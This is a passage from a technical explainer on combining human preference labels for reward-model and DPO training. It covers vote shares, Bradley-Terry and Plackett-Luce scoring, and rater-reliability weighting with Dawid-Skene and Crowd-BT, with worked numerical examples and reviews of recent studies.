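−[s × ln(q) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − q)],

where s is the share of raters who chose the first response and q is the model's predicted probability of that choice. This loss is smallest when q equals s. With a 3–2 vote, pushing q above 0.6 makes the loss worse, whereas a majority label favours pushing it all the way to 1. The same kind of target works for DPO. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, writes the DPO loss with each outcome weighted by the probability that people choose it, and a vote share is an estimate of that probability.

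A developer who keeps every label as a separate training example is already doing this, because the losses from three labels for one response and two for the other add up to exactly five times the loss above.

When a reward model is trained on majority labels, the strength of the preference it learns depends on how many people rate each comparison. Vote shares avoid this effect. Suppose that every comparison in a dataset splits people 70 to 30 and that the reward model can tell which response is the more popular kind. It learns a 70 percent preference from single labels or vote shares, but 84 percent from the majority of five raters and 92 percent from the majority of eleven. If the 30 percent are mistakes, this sharpening is useful because it brings the model closer to the right answer. If they are real preferences, the model becomes overconfident about what people want.

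Vote shares from a few raters are noisy. Five people drawn from a population that splits 70 to 30 will all choose the more popular response about 17 percent of the time, so a target of 1 doesn't mean that everyone in the population agrees. These errors average out over many similar comparisons, but a model that memorizes individual comparisons will also learn their errors.

Much of the evidence for vote shares is indirect. Narimanzadeh and colleagues simulated raters with different tastes and thresholds. They compared a majority of three yes/no votes per item with a method that scored items from pairwise comparisons and discarded nothing. The pairwise method classified items more accurately under most conditions with subjective raters. But its raters also answered a different question, so the improvement can't all be credited to keeping minority opinions.

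AI judges don't seem to learn on their own how human votes split. Kohli cites *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) as finding that their scores are poorly calibrated on items where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 31,250 human labels, with several raters per item, so that researchers could study the whole spread of preferences. Developers can't easily get the split by polling many AI judges either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that the vote shares of 32 models came about as close to human vote shares as the votes of two to four randomly drawn people would. The study used language-inference tasks, and preferences may differ, but the result suggests that developers need human votes to estimate how people split.

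The number of votes needed also depends on the purpose. Li and colleagues cite work showing that when a model is trained on vote shares, extra labels can stop helping at different points, depending on whether the model must match the shares or only rank items by uncertainty. A later section covers whether to spend the budget on repeat labels or new comparisons.

Whether to use a single winning label or the vote shares also depends on what the labels are for. Coyne considers a single winner defensible for objective facts, because of Condorcet's argument, and vote shares more appropriate for community standards. If raters act as representatives who settle the matter, majority rule is the usual default, but it needs a separate argument about fairness, which the later discussion of voting theory covers.

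### Ties and contested comparisons

An even number of raters can tie. With four raters who are each right 70 percent of the time, ties occur in 26 percent of comparisons. If the developer breaks them at random, the result is right 78.4 percent of the time, the same as with three raters, so the fourth label doesn't improve accuracy. The label is still useful if the developer trains on vote shares instead, because a 2–2 vote becomes a target of 0.5.

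Many developers discard ties and other contested comparisons, on the argument that labels on close calls are nearly random. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time overall, but only 58.6 percent of the time (17 of 29) when they had originally called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested models only on comparisons labelled "much better". With only 29 comparisons the exact figure is uncertain, but it is close enough to 50 percent to make the decision understandable.

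Dropping comparisons based on their votes can also exaggerate how widely a preference is shared. In the earlier dataset, every comparison splits people 70 to 30. If the developer asks five raters about each one and keeps only the unanimous results, about 17 percent of the comparisons remain, and the popular response wins 98.6 percent of those. A preference shared by 70 percent of people then looks almost universal, although the remaining comparisons were as contested as the rest and were kept only because of which raters happened to answer.

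Dropping contested comparisons removes the cases where people's values conflict or the responses are close in quality, so the reward model has to extrapolate to them from easier examples. The researchers who collected the research-report comparisons deliberately kept difficult pairs because they considered obvious ones less useful for training. Requiring unanimity would have removed 42 percent of their data.

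Removing items that raters disagree on makes a test set easier, so a developer who does this will tend to report a better match with human judgement even if the model or metric hasn't changed. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used five raters per item and grouped the items by how well the raters agreed. Automatic metrics matched human scores more closely on items with higher agreement.

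## Turning pairwise choices into scores

Most comparisons have only one label, so developers usually combine labels across comparisons by fitting scores that predict the raters' choices. The Bradley-Terry model turns those scores into predictions. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Zermelo in 1929 and its formal treatment to Bradley and Terry in 1952.

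### From a score gap to a probability

If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A leads by 1, 88 percent if A leads by 2, and 95 percent if A leads by 3. Rearranging the formula gives the gap as the log-odds of the choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing A. If 70 percent of raters choose A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

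Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list the assumptions about raters that this formula requires. The assumptions are that every response has a fixed true score, and that each rater adds a personal error to each score and picks the response with the higher total. Across raters, the difference between the two errors must follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. If the difference were normally distributed instead, the result would be the older Thurstone model, which makes almost the same predictions in practice.

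The same formula follows if the randomness lies within each person. A gap of 0.85 can therefore mean that 70 percent of raters firmly prefer A, or that every rater would pick A seven times out of ten. A later section covers what a pooled score means when raters are divided, as in the first case.

### The reward-model loss

Suppose that the choices are independent. The probability of the whole dataset is then the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, and the best scores are those that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. For one comparison with winner w and loser l, this gives

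loss = −ln P(w over l) = ln(1 + exp(−(r_w − r_l))).

Training minimizes this loss averaged over all comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. A neural network computes each score from the prompt and the response, so training changes the scores only by changing the network's weights.

Each label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the slope of the loss, which has size 1 − P(w over l). This is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the winner is already 3 points ahead, and 0.95 when the winner is 3 points behind. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore have the most influence. This corrects a reward model that is wrong, but it also gives a large influence to a rater who misclicks on an obvious comparison. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) lists sensitivity to noisy data among the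 model's main limitations.

### Why comparisons must link the responses

Only the differences between scores matter, so statisticians must set the overall level, either by requiring the scores to sum to zero or by setting one score to zero.

Pairwise comparisons can put all the items on one scale only if they connect all the items. Suppose raters compare response A with B and C with D, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other. Adding 5 to the scores of C and D leaves the predictions for both pairs unchanged, so the data can't show whether C is better than A. Comparisons between B and C would link the pairs.

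Even when comparisons link all the items, the best-fitting scores may not be finite. If an item wins all its comparisons, for example, raising its score always improves the fit. Ford proved in 1957 that a unique finite solution exists only if, in every split of the items into two groups, each group has an item that beat one in the other. Penalizing large scores keeps them finite even when this condition fails.

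Preference data for language models falls far short of Ford's condition. Fang and colleagues report that the public dataset HH-RLHF has 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so a typical response appears in one comparison. Chatbot Arena compares whole language models rather than single responses, and Sun and colleagues count 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models.

Reward models still work because one network scores every response. If raters reject responses with factual errors on a thousand prompts, the network can learn to give lower scores to responses with such errors on a prompt it has never seen. Fang and colleagues describe this as a change from estimating separate scores to learning a function. The quality of the links between prompts therefore depends on the features the network learns.

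Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how scores compare across prompts. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a question about the sea would change none of the predicted choices. If one of those responses scores 4 and a poem written for a different prompt scores 6, the labels alone don't establish that the poem is better.

Raters could instead compare responses to different prompts, which the formula permits. Sun and colleagues tried this with existing reward models as simulated raters. Training on these comparisons produced better reward models, especially when the two responses to one prompt were similar in quality. But a reward model can score a poem and a recipe on one scale, while people may find it much harder to say which is better.

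### A worked example

Suppose raters prefer A to B in 7 of 10 comparisons, and B to C in 7 of 10. Each result gives a score gap of 0.85, so A is 1.69 points above C, and the model predicts that A will beat C 84 percent of the time even though raters never compared the two.

Now suppose raters do compare A with C ten times, and the result is 5 to 5. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 12 of its 20 comparisons, B won 10 and C won 8. By symmetry, B can be set to 0, with A at some score d and C at −d. The condition for A is then

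10 × P(A over B) + 10 × P(A over C) = 12,

where the two gaps are d and 2d. The solution is d ≈ 0.27.

| Comparison | Actual wins for the first response | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7 | 5.7 |
| B against C | 7 | 5.7 |
| A against C | 5 | 6.3 |

The fit gets all the totals right and all three results wrong. It also understates how clearly raters preferred A to B.

Zermelo's method finds these scores by repeatedly updating each response's strength, exp(score), which starts at 1. The new strength is the response's number of wins divided by the sum, over its opponents, of (number of comparisons)/(own strength + opponent's strength). In the first round, A gets 12/(10/2 + 10/2) = 1.2, B gets 1 and C gets 0.8. After further rounds, the strengths settle at about 1.31, 1 and 0.76. The scores are their logarithms, 0.27, 0 and −0.27.

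Ten comparisons per pair are too few to reject the model. By the standard likelihood-ratio test, a mismatch at least this large would occur about one time in seven even if the model were right. If the same percentages held over 100 comparisons per pair, chance would produce such a mismatch less than once in 100,000 times.

This assumption is called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Here A should beat C at least 70 percent of the time. Real preferences can break this rule when, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts it, different attributes dominate different comparisons. Raters might prefer A to B for its accuracy and B to C for its clarity, but focus mainly on tone when comparing A with C.

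In a full cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 7 to 3. Every response then has ten wins, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50 percent chance of winning in every pair, even though raters clearly preferred one response in each.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a subtler case, in which four responses fall into two groups of two and no set of scores fits the preferences among them. The average log-odds favour the first group, but the best-fitting scores are higher on average for the second. The log-odds favour the first group largely because one of its responses wins one matchup 98 percent of the time. If each response is weighted by how often the language model writes it, the first group wins only about 48 percent of comparisons with the second. The two groups are close enough that which one is favoured depends on the method of averaging.

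Assuming transitivity leaves fewer values to estimate. Nine responses form 36 pairs, each with its own percentage, but the Bradley-Terry model requires only eight gaps between scores. Some newer models can represent cyclic preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses one that describes each response with several numbers instead of a single score. But when preferences are cyclic, no response is the best, so a developer must still decide what to train towards.

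### Rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is its strength divided by the total strength of the responses still available:

P(A, then B, then C) = s_A/(s_A + s_B + s_C) × s_B/(s_B + s_C).

If three responses have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38 percent. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability, which is a sum with one term for each choice. If a rater picks only the best of N responses, the developer can use the first factor alone.

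A ranking of nine responses contributes eight terms to this loss, whereas splitting it into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, contributes 36. Fang and colleagues point out that pairs from one ranking may depend on each other, so fitting them as independent comparisons uses a model known to be wrong. The resulting scores can still be useful, but the usual formulas will understate their uncertainty.

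Plackett-Luce also assumes that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other responses are available. Suppose raters split evenly between a short answer and a long one, and the developer then adds a near-copy of the short answer. Plackett-Luce predicts that each of the three will be the favourite a third of the time, but half the raters may still prefer the long one. Language models often write such near-copies. The AI judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested broke the assumption more directly, because replacing a third response sometimes reversed how they ranked the other two.

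### Ties and stated strength

A common practice is to count a tie in the loss as half a win for each response, as in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026). This rule can't predict how often raters will declare a tie. Models by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) include ties as a third outcome.

Developers also have several ways to include statements such as "much better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, review three:

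- Llama 2, a language model from Meta, used a margin. Training subtracts a number from the score gap before computing the loss, for example 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A strong preference then requires a wider gap to reach the same loss.
- Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by the strength, as an earlier section described. This makes strong preferences count more but sets no particular size for the gap.
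- Gunter and colleagues (2024) converted strength into a target probability. Example targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 correspond to score gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

In all three, the developer has to choose the numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn them from the data with an ordered logit model, which uses thresholds to divide the range of possible score gaps into ratings, with ties in the middle and stronger preferences further out. Suppose the thresholds are at 0.5 and 2 on each side of zero, and the true gap is 1 in favour of A. A rater perceives this gap with logistic noise added, so she calls the pair a tie 20 percent of the time, A slightly better 35 percent, A much better 27 percent, and B better 18 percent.

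The researchers trained three language models as reward models on the human labels in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on two benchmarks. The symmetric version of their method, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, and tied for last in another. Its advantage was modest, and no way of including preference strength was consistently best.

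In one combination, the new method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The average score gap on wrong answers also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5. The smaller gap is harder to interpret because the method penalizes large thresholds, and this penalty may shrink all the gaps, including those on correct answers. Predictions of strength were within one level of the human label 85 percent of the time on validation data, but only 72.5 percent of the time on the test set.

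When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of the training labels at random, performance stayed about the same. Moving every label by one level also made little difference. Learned thresholds can correct for a habit that all raters share, such as choosing "much better" too often, but they can correct for differences between raters only if each rater has separate thresholds. How quickly a rater answers can also indicate the strength of a preference, as a later section discusses.

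### Pairwise scores against majority votes

Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested three yes/no votes per item against scores from comparisons in a simulation with 512 items and 100 raters. Each item, such as a comment that might be toxic, had a true rating, and the correct label was "yes" if that rating was above the average of zero.

In the comparison method, raters judged randomly chosen pairs and could declare a tie when two items seemed close. The Elo system, best known from chess, turned the results into ratings. After each comparison, points move from the loser to the winner, with more points moving when the result is more surprising. Fang and colleagues describe Elo as a way of fitting the Bradley-Terry model one result at a time. Items with a final rating above zero received a "yes".

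As expected, comparisons did better when raters' thresholds for saying yes varied widely, because comparing two items requires no threshold. A moderate tendency to call close pairs equal even improved the ratings, since each tie brought the ratings of two similar items closer together.

To test bias, the researchers gave about half the items an irrelevant feature, such as the race of the person in a profile photo, that lowered raters' judgements on average. Both majority voting and comparisons reproduced the bias, but the bias was larger with majority voting.

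The results for careless raters are weaker than they first appear. When some raters answered at random, 1,536 comparisons were as accurate as the same number of votes, three on each of 512 items. Comparisons were more accurate only when raters made more of them while the voting method stayed at three votes per item, so part of that advantage came from collecting more labels. In a separate test with widely varying thresholds, the researchers gave the voting method more votes per item, and comparisons were still more accurate at equal numbers of tasks, by a slightly smaller margin.

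The simulation suited comparisons in one respect, because the correct cut-off was the average item, where Elo ratings are centred. Comparisons yield only relative ratings, so if only 3 percent of comments were toxic, the developer would need some other way to decide where toxicity begins. The simulation also varied each kind of disagreement separately and assumed that opinions cluster around one average.

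The researchers also collected real data, but only to learn how many comparisons a larger project would need. Two workers judged each of the 820 possible pairs of 41 Twitter conversations. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew roughly as N × log N, where N is the number of items, so going from 512 to 1,024 items would take about 2.2 times as many. The researchers measured accuracy against the ratings from the full set of comparisons, so this experiment can't show whether comparisons work better than votes with real people.

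For language-model training, the study is most relevant to choosing between labelling responses individually and comparing them. It doesn't test a majority vote on repeated comparisons against a Bradley-Terry fit to the same comparisons. Developers can use both, since the winner of a majority vote can become a training label for the reward model.

### Bradley-Terry against a plain classifier

Random errors shrink score gaps. If 20 percent of labels are coin tosses, a response that 90 percent of careful raters prefer wins only 82 percent of the time, and its score lead falls from 2.2 to 1.5. The order stays the same, so enough data can often recover it. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) simulated rankings of ten items and reached its accuracy target with up to 40 percent coin tosses when the remaining choices were fairly reliable. When those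 choices were noisy too, it missed the target even without coin tosses. In a larger simulation, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found the same scaling trend, with a slightly looser fit, after noise changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels.

Sun and colleagues questioned whether developers need the Bradley-Terry loss. They argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses only has to rank them correctly, so its scores can be transformed in any way that preserves the order. Their alternative splits each comparison into two training examples, with the winner labeled "won" and the loser labeled "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict, from one response alone, whether it won, and its predicted log-odds of winning serve as the score.

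Their experiments covered six language models and two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models simulated the raters and made more mistakes when two responses had similar scores. Between 5 and 38 percent of labels were wrong, depending on the setting. The researchers trained small reward models on 40,000 labels, used each to choose the best of 500 responses, and checked the choice against the simulated rater's scores.

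Bradley-Terry did better than the classifier when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong. As errors increased, the classifier lost less accuracy and overtook Bradley-Terry. The classifier also did better across datasets of 5,000 to 40,000 labels at one noise setting. Part of the comparison used the same kind of network for both methods, so the classifier's advantage doesn't come only from a better type of classifier.

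Human preference labels may well have error rates in the range where the classifier did better. If all the disagreement between the research-report experts in the previous section were error, each expert would be wrong about 17 percent of the time. But some disagreement reflects different tastes, and the experiment didn't include raters whose tastes differed.

The simulated errors also followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with the true scores multiplied by a constant. The method therefore did worse even though its assumption about raters was correct, which suggests that the difficulty was learning from a limited number of noisy labels. The experiment can't show how either method performs when most raters make the same mistake, such as preferring confident falsehoods.

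Ranking responses correctly may also not be enough for reinforcement learning. Picking the best of 500 responses depends only on their ranking, but many training methods reinforce a response according to how far its score is above the group average. Two reward models that rank responses identically but have different gaps between scores would then train the language model differently.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines the Bradley-Terry loss with separate scores for individual qualities and proves that accurate individual scores also limit the error on pairwise choices. This fits the result from Wang and colleagues, whose best reward model was trained on scores first and then on pairwise choices.

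Another approach is to include label errors in the formula. If every label has a probability e of being flipped, the predicted chance of seeing A chosen becomes (1 − e) × P(A over B) + e × P(B over A). A label that strongly contradicts the scores then has increasingly little influence on them, because it is more likely to be an error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists annotator fatigue among the causes of such errors, but warns that estimates of the error rates can be brittle in reward modelling. A single rate for all raters is also crude, since careful raters make fewer mistakes than careless ones.

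## Weighting raters by reliability

A developer who can tell careful raters from careless ones can give the careful raters' labels more weight. If the developer knows each rater's reliability (the probability that her label is correct), a short calculation gives the best weights. Usually the developer doesn't know these reliabilities and has to estimate them from the same labels that are being weighted.

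### The best weight for a known reliability

Suppose that one of two responses is correct, and that each is equally likely to be the correct one before anyone votes. A rater with reliability q picks the short answer. She does so with probability q if it is correct and 1 − q if it isn't, so her vote multiplies the odds in its favour by q/(1 − q). If raters err independently, each further vote multiplies the odds again. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so each vote adds

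w = ln(q / (1 − q))

to the total for the response that the rater picked. This weight is the log-odds of her reliability. The response with the larger total is more likely to be correct, so no other way of combining the votes is right more often.

A rater with a reliability of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and one with 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. If the first rater picks the short answer and three raters at 0.6 pick the long one, the short answer wins by 2.20 to 1.22. The odds that she is right are 9/1.5³, or 2.67 to 1, which is a probability of about 73 percent. It would take six raters at 0.6 to outvote her. Over many comparisons, the weighted vote of these four people is right 90 percent of the time, because the first rater always decides it. If all four votes counted equally, with ties broken at random, the result would be right 75.6 percent of the time.

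A rater who is right 50 percent of the time does no better than guessing and has a weight of zero. Below 50 percent the weight is negative, so a rater who is right 10 percent of the time is as informative as one who is right 90 percent of the time, once the developer reverses her labels.

When the estimated reliability is near 0 or 1, small errors in it change the weight greatly. The weight is 2.94 at 0.95, 4.60 at 0.99 and infinite at 1. A rater who has answered all ten of her questions correctly would therefore overrule everyone else. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every rater's record, which gives this rater an estimate of 11/12 and a weight of 2.40.

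### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It estimates the labels and the raters' reliabilities together, using each to improve the other. For example, suppose three raters have judged the same 100 comparisons and all agree on 44. The first rater disagrees with the other two on 12, the second on 14 and the third on 30.

1. Guess the labels. The usual first guess is the majority vote.
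2. Estimate each rater's reliability from how often she matches the guess. This gives 0.88, 0.86 and 0.70.
3. Recompute the labels with log-odds weights, keeping them as probabilities. Where the first rater stands alone, her weight of 1.99 faces a combined 2.66, so the majority is right with a probability of only 66 percent.
4. Re-estimate the reliabilities from these probabilities. The first rater now earns 0.34 of a correct answer for each of those 12 comparisons, where she earned nothing before. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

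| Stage | First rater | Second rater | Third rater | Chance that the majority is right when the first rater stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the majority vote | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 66% |
| After one update | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 58% |
| At the end | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 40% |

By the end, the first rater outvotes the other two, because the third rater disagrees with both colleagues so often that her vote adds little to the second rater's.

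Dawid and Skene's full version replaces each rater's single reliability with a table, called a confusion matrix, that gives her probability of choosing each label for each possible true label. If the options are "first", "equal" and "second", the matrix can represent a rater who chooses well but answers "equal" whenever she is unsure. The procedure is a case of expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting models with hidden quantities. No round can make the observed labels less probable, but the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best, so the first guess matters.

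*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared Dawid-Skene with majority voting on simulated labels for a yes/no task. The 12 raters were five experts, five mediocre raters and two who were wrong at least half the time. With three, five or seven votes per item, Dawid-Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting did.

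The same simulation tested a simpler rule that one company had used in production. Every rater started with a weight of 1, gained 0.1 for agreeing with the weighted consensus and lost 0.1 for disagreeing, up to a maximum of 2. This rule matched majority voting exactly at three votes per item and beat it by about two points at seven. Anyone who agrees with the consensus more than half the time eventually reaches the maximum, so the typical expert and the typical mediocre rater both ended with a weight of 2. Beskorovainyi recommends estimating ability as Dawid and Skene do, or at least using log-odds weights.

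### A reliability for each rater in the Bradley-Terry model

Dawid-Skene treats each comparison as a separate question. When the same responses appear in several comparisons, or when a reward model scores them all, the scores carry information from one comparison to another. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined the two ideas in a model known as Crowd-BT. It resembles the formula for flipped labels at the end of the previous section, but each rater k has her own reliability q_k:

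P(k picks A over B) = q_k × P(A over B) + (1 − q_k) × P(B over A).

An alternative multiplies the score gap by a number for each rater, so the probability that rater k prefers A to B becomes 1/(1 + exp(−α_k(r_A − r_B))). Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, call α_k the rater's trust. A rater with α_k = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a rater with α_k = 0 guesses, and a rater with a negative α_k tends to pick the worse response.

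The two formulas describe different kinds of carelessness. The table shows how often a rater would pick the better response.

| Score gap | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, q = 0.8 | Trust of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| 6 | over 99% | 80% | 92% |

In Crowd-BT, a rater can make mistakes on easy comparisons as well as hard ones, like someone who sometimes clicks without reading. In the trust formula, a rater makes few mistakes when the two responses differ greatly, which better describes someone who reads everything but has trouble telling similar responses apart.

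In both models, the effect of a surprising label depends on who gave it. Suppose a rater picks a response that scores 3 points lower than the other. Under Crowd-BT, the chance that the label matches the true preference is 17 percent if her reliability is 0.8, but 49 percent if it is 0.95. *RE-PO* (2025) uses probabilities of this kind to train a language model. It alternates between estimating whether each label is correct and updating the model and the raters' reliabilities. Shejole and Agarwal (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use EM to fit scores and rater competence together, and report that the result is robust to both random and hostile raters.

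### Why raters need comparisons in common

Reliability estimates draw on agreement between raters. If two raters with reliabilities a and b err independently, and each response is equally likely to be the better one, their rate of agreement satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

In the example with 100 comparisons, the first and second raters agree on 74, the first and third on 58, and the second and third on 56. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so the first rater's reliability is 0.9, as before. With only two raters, the developer would have only the 0.48, which fits reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 but also two reliabilities of about 0.85.

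Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, apply this principle to larger groups. They calculate how strongly each pair of raters' votes vary together and find the set of weights that best accounts for all the pairs (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix). They then use a weighted vote to give each comparison one label and train an ordinary reward model on those labels. In simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, the weighted vote had a lower error rate than majority voting about 90 percent of the time. The difference was usually between 0 and 4 percentage points and was larger when the raters' error rates varied more. But the method requires every rater to judge every comparison, and developers usually collect preference data very differently.

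When two raters share no comparisons, their rate of agreement can't be measured, and each rater's own choices aren't enough to estimate her reliability. Suppose a rater picks the apparently better kind of response 73 percent of the time. She could be a careful rater (trust of 1) whose comparisons have a score gap of 1, or a less careful one (trust of 0.5) whose comparisons have a gap of 2. Her choices can't distinguish these cases because the predictions depend only on trust multiplied by the gap, which is 1 in both.

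Hosseini and colleagues prove that the trust formula gives a unique answer, apart from the overall scale and direction of the scores, if two conditions hold. The comparisons must connect all the responses, and shared comparisons between responses of unequal quality must connect all the raters who aren't guessing. Two raters with no comparisons in common can still be connected if each shares some with a third.

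When each comparison gets only one label, raters can be compared only through a shared reward model. The model can be trained on other raters' labels, and a rater's reliability can then be estimated from how well their choices fit its predictions. Hosseini and colleagues train their own models this way but note that their proof doesn't cover it. The estimate depends on how accurate the reward model is on that rater's prompts. If a developer sends all the chemistry questions to one chemist and the reward model is poor at chemistry, her correct labels will look like mistakes.

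### A test with human labels

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid-Skene to real preference data and trained language models on the result. Their main dataset, MultiPref, has four labels per comparison. They ran the full version of Dawid-Skene, with ties as a possible true label, and dropped every comparison whose most probable label was a tie.

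They then weighted the remaining comparisons in DPO training by how much the reliable raters agreed. They limited the weights so that a unanimous comparison counted less than twice as much as one whose weighted votes split evenly. Without this limit, evenly split comparisons counted for nothing, and the method did no better than ordinary DPO.

The baselines were DPO and two related training methods, SimPO and IPO, all using labels that counted raters equally. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured their win rates against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks with AI judges. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, reliability weighting raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6 to 38.3 percent and the Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. Across all models, methods and datasets, 32 of 36 results improved, and 15 of those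 improvements were statistically significant.

Most of the gain came from the Dawid-Skene step. Without it, the length-corrected win rate fell to 35.8 percent, while removing only the training weights left it at 37.5 percent. But this step also labelled 29 percent of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12 percent under equal voting, so the new method trained on about 7,400 comparisons and the baseline on about 9,200. The improvement could come from giving reliable raters more weight or from dropping contested comparisons.

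Huang and colleagues tested one alternative by dropping the comparisons that raters had said they were least confident about. This raised the length-corrected win rate only to 36.1 percent, so removing low-confidence comparisons isn't enough, though removing the ones with the most disagreement might be. Shuffling the raters' identities before estimating reliability would be a better test, because any gain that remained could not depend on knowing who gave which label.

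The second dataset, HelpSteer2, comes close to such a test. It has no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated all the labels in the first position as one rater's, all those in the second as another's, and so on for six positions. Results improved there too. The researchers take this as evidence that the positions capture real differences in how people labelled, and the positions do differ in average score and spread. The improvement also suggests that much of the benefit doesn't require identifying careful people. The largest gains on this dataset came with SimPO, where ordinary training had badly damaged the models. Llama's uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.3 to 25.6 percent, still below the 31.6 percent it scored before any of this training.

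The raters' estimated reliabilities on MultiPref averaged 0.65, with most between 0.5 and 0.8. Most raters below 0.4 had labelled very little, so a low score often reflected a lack of data rather than poor work.

### A weight for each comparison

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every comparison its own weight w between 0 and 1, so it doesn't need rater identities. It uses the Crowd-BT formula with w in place of the rater's reliability. A weight of 1 treats the label as correct, 0.5 gives it no effect, and 0 reverses it.

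Training starts with ordinary DPO. The algorithm then measures how strongly the model's preference contradicts each label, relative to the typical spread across the dataset. Labels that match the model's preference or contradict it only mildly keep a weight of exactly 1, and the algorithm lowers the weights of the rest. It then alternates between training with the new weights and updating them. A penalty on lowering weights keeps most of them at 1. Without it, the algorithm could discount any label that didn't fit.

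Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and unflipped labels were equally common, even someone who knew the true score gap d would have a 1/(1 + exp(|d|)) chance of misjudging whether a label had been flipped. That chance is 30 percent for a comparison that splits people 70 to 30, so only labels on clear-cut comparisons can be corrected with much confidence.

All the errors in their tests were artificial. In a simulation with errors only on clear-cut comparisons, the method flagged 95 percent of the flipped labels and 0.8 percent of the correct ones. For the language-model test, they took 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and flipped up to 30 percent of the labels at random. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on this data and compared its responses with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, using the reward model from Liu and colleagues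 to pick the better response.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The new method kept its win rate as the researchers flipped more labels, but it flagged only about 30 percent of the flipped labels. It also flagged 11 to 13 percent of the correct ones, so at best half of its flags were right. PLC-DPO, an earlier method that also adjusts each comparison separately, did equally well while spreading its corrections evenly over flipped and correct labels. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers flipped no labels. Finding flipped labels therefore can't explain all of the gain over DPO. Softer targets alone don't explain it either,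 because a baseline that softened every label by the same amount did worse than DPO.

Randomly flipped labels are also the easiest errors to handle. If errors depend on a feature of the responses, such as a confident tone, the model may learn the error in the first round of DPO, and the algorithm will then lower the weight of correct labels. Luo and colleagues warn that such errors can break their method's starting point even when most labels are correct.

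### Reversing a hostile rater

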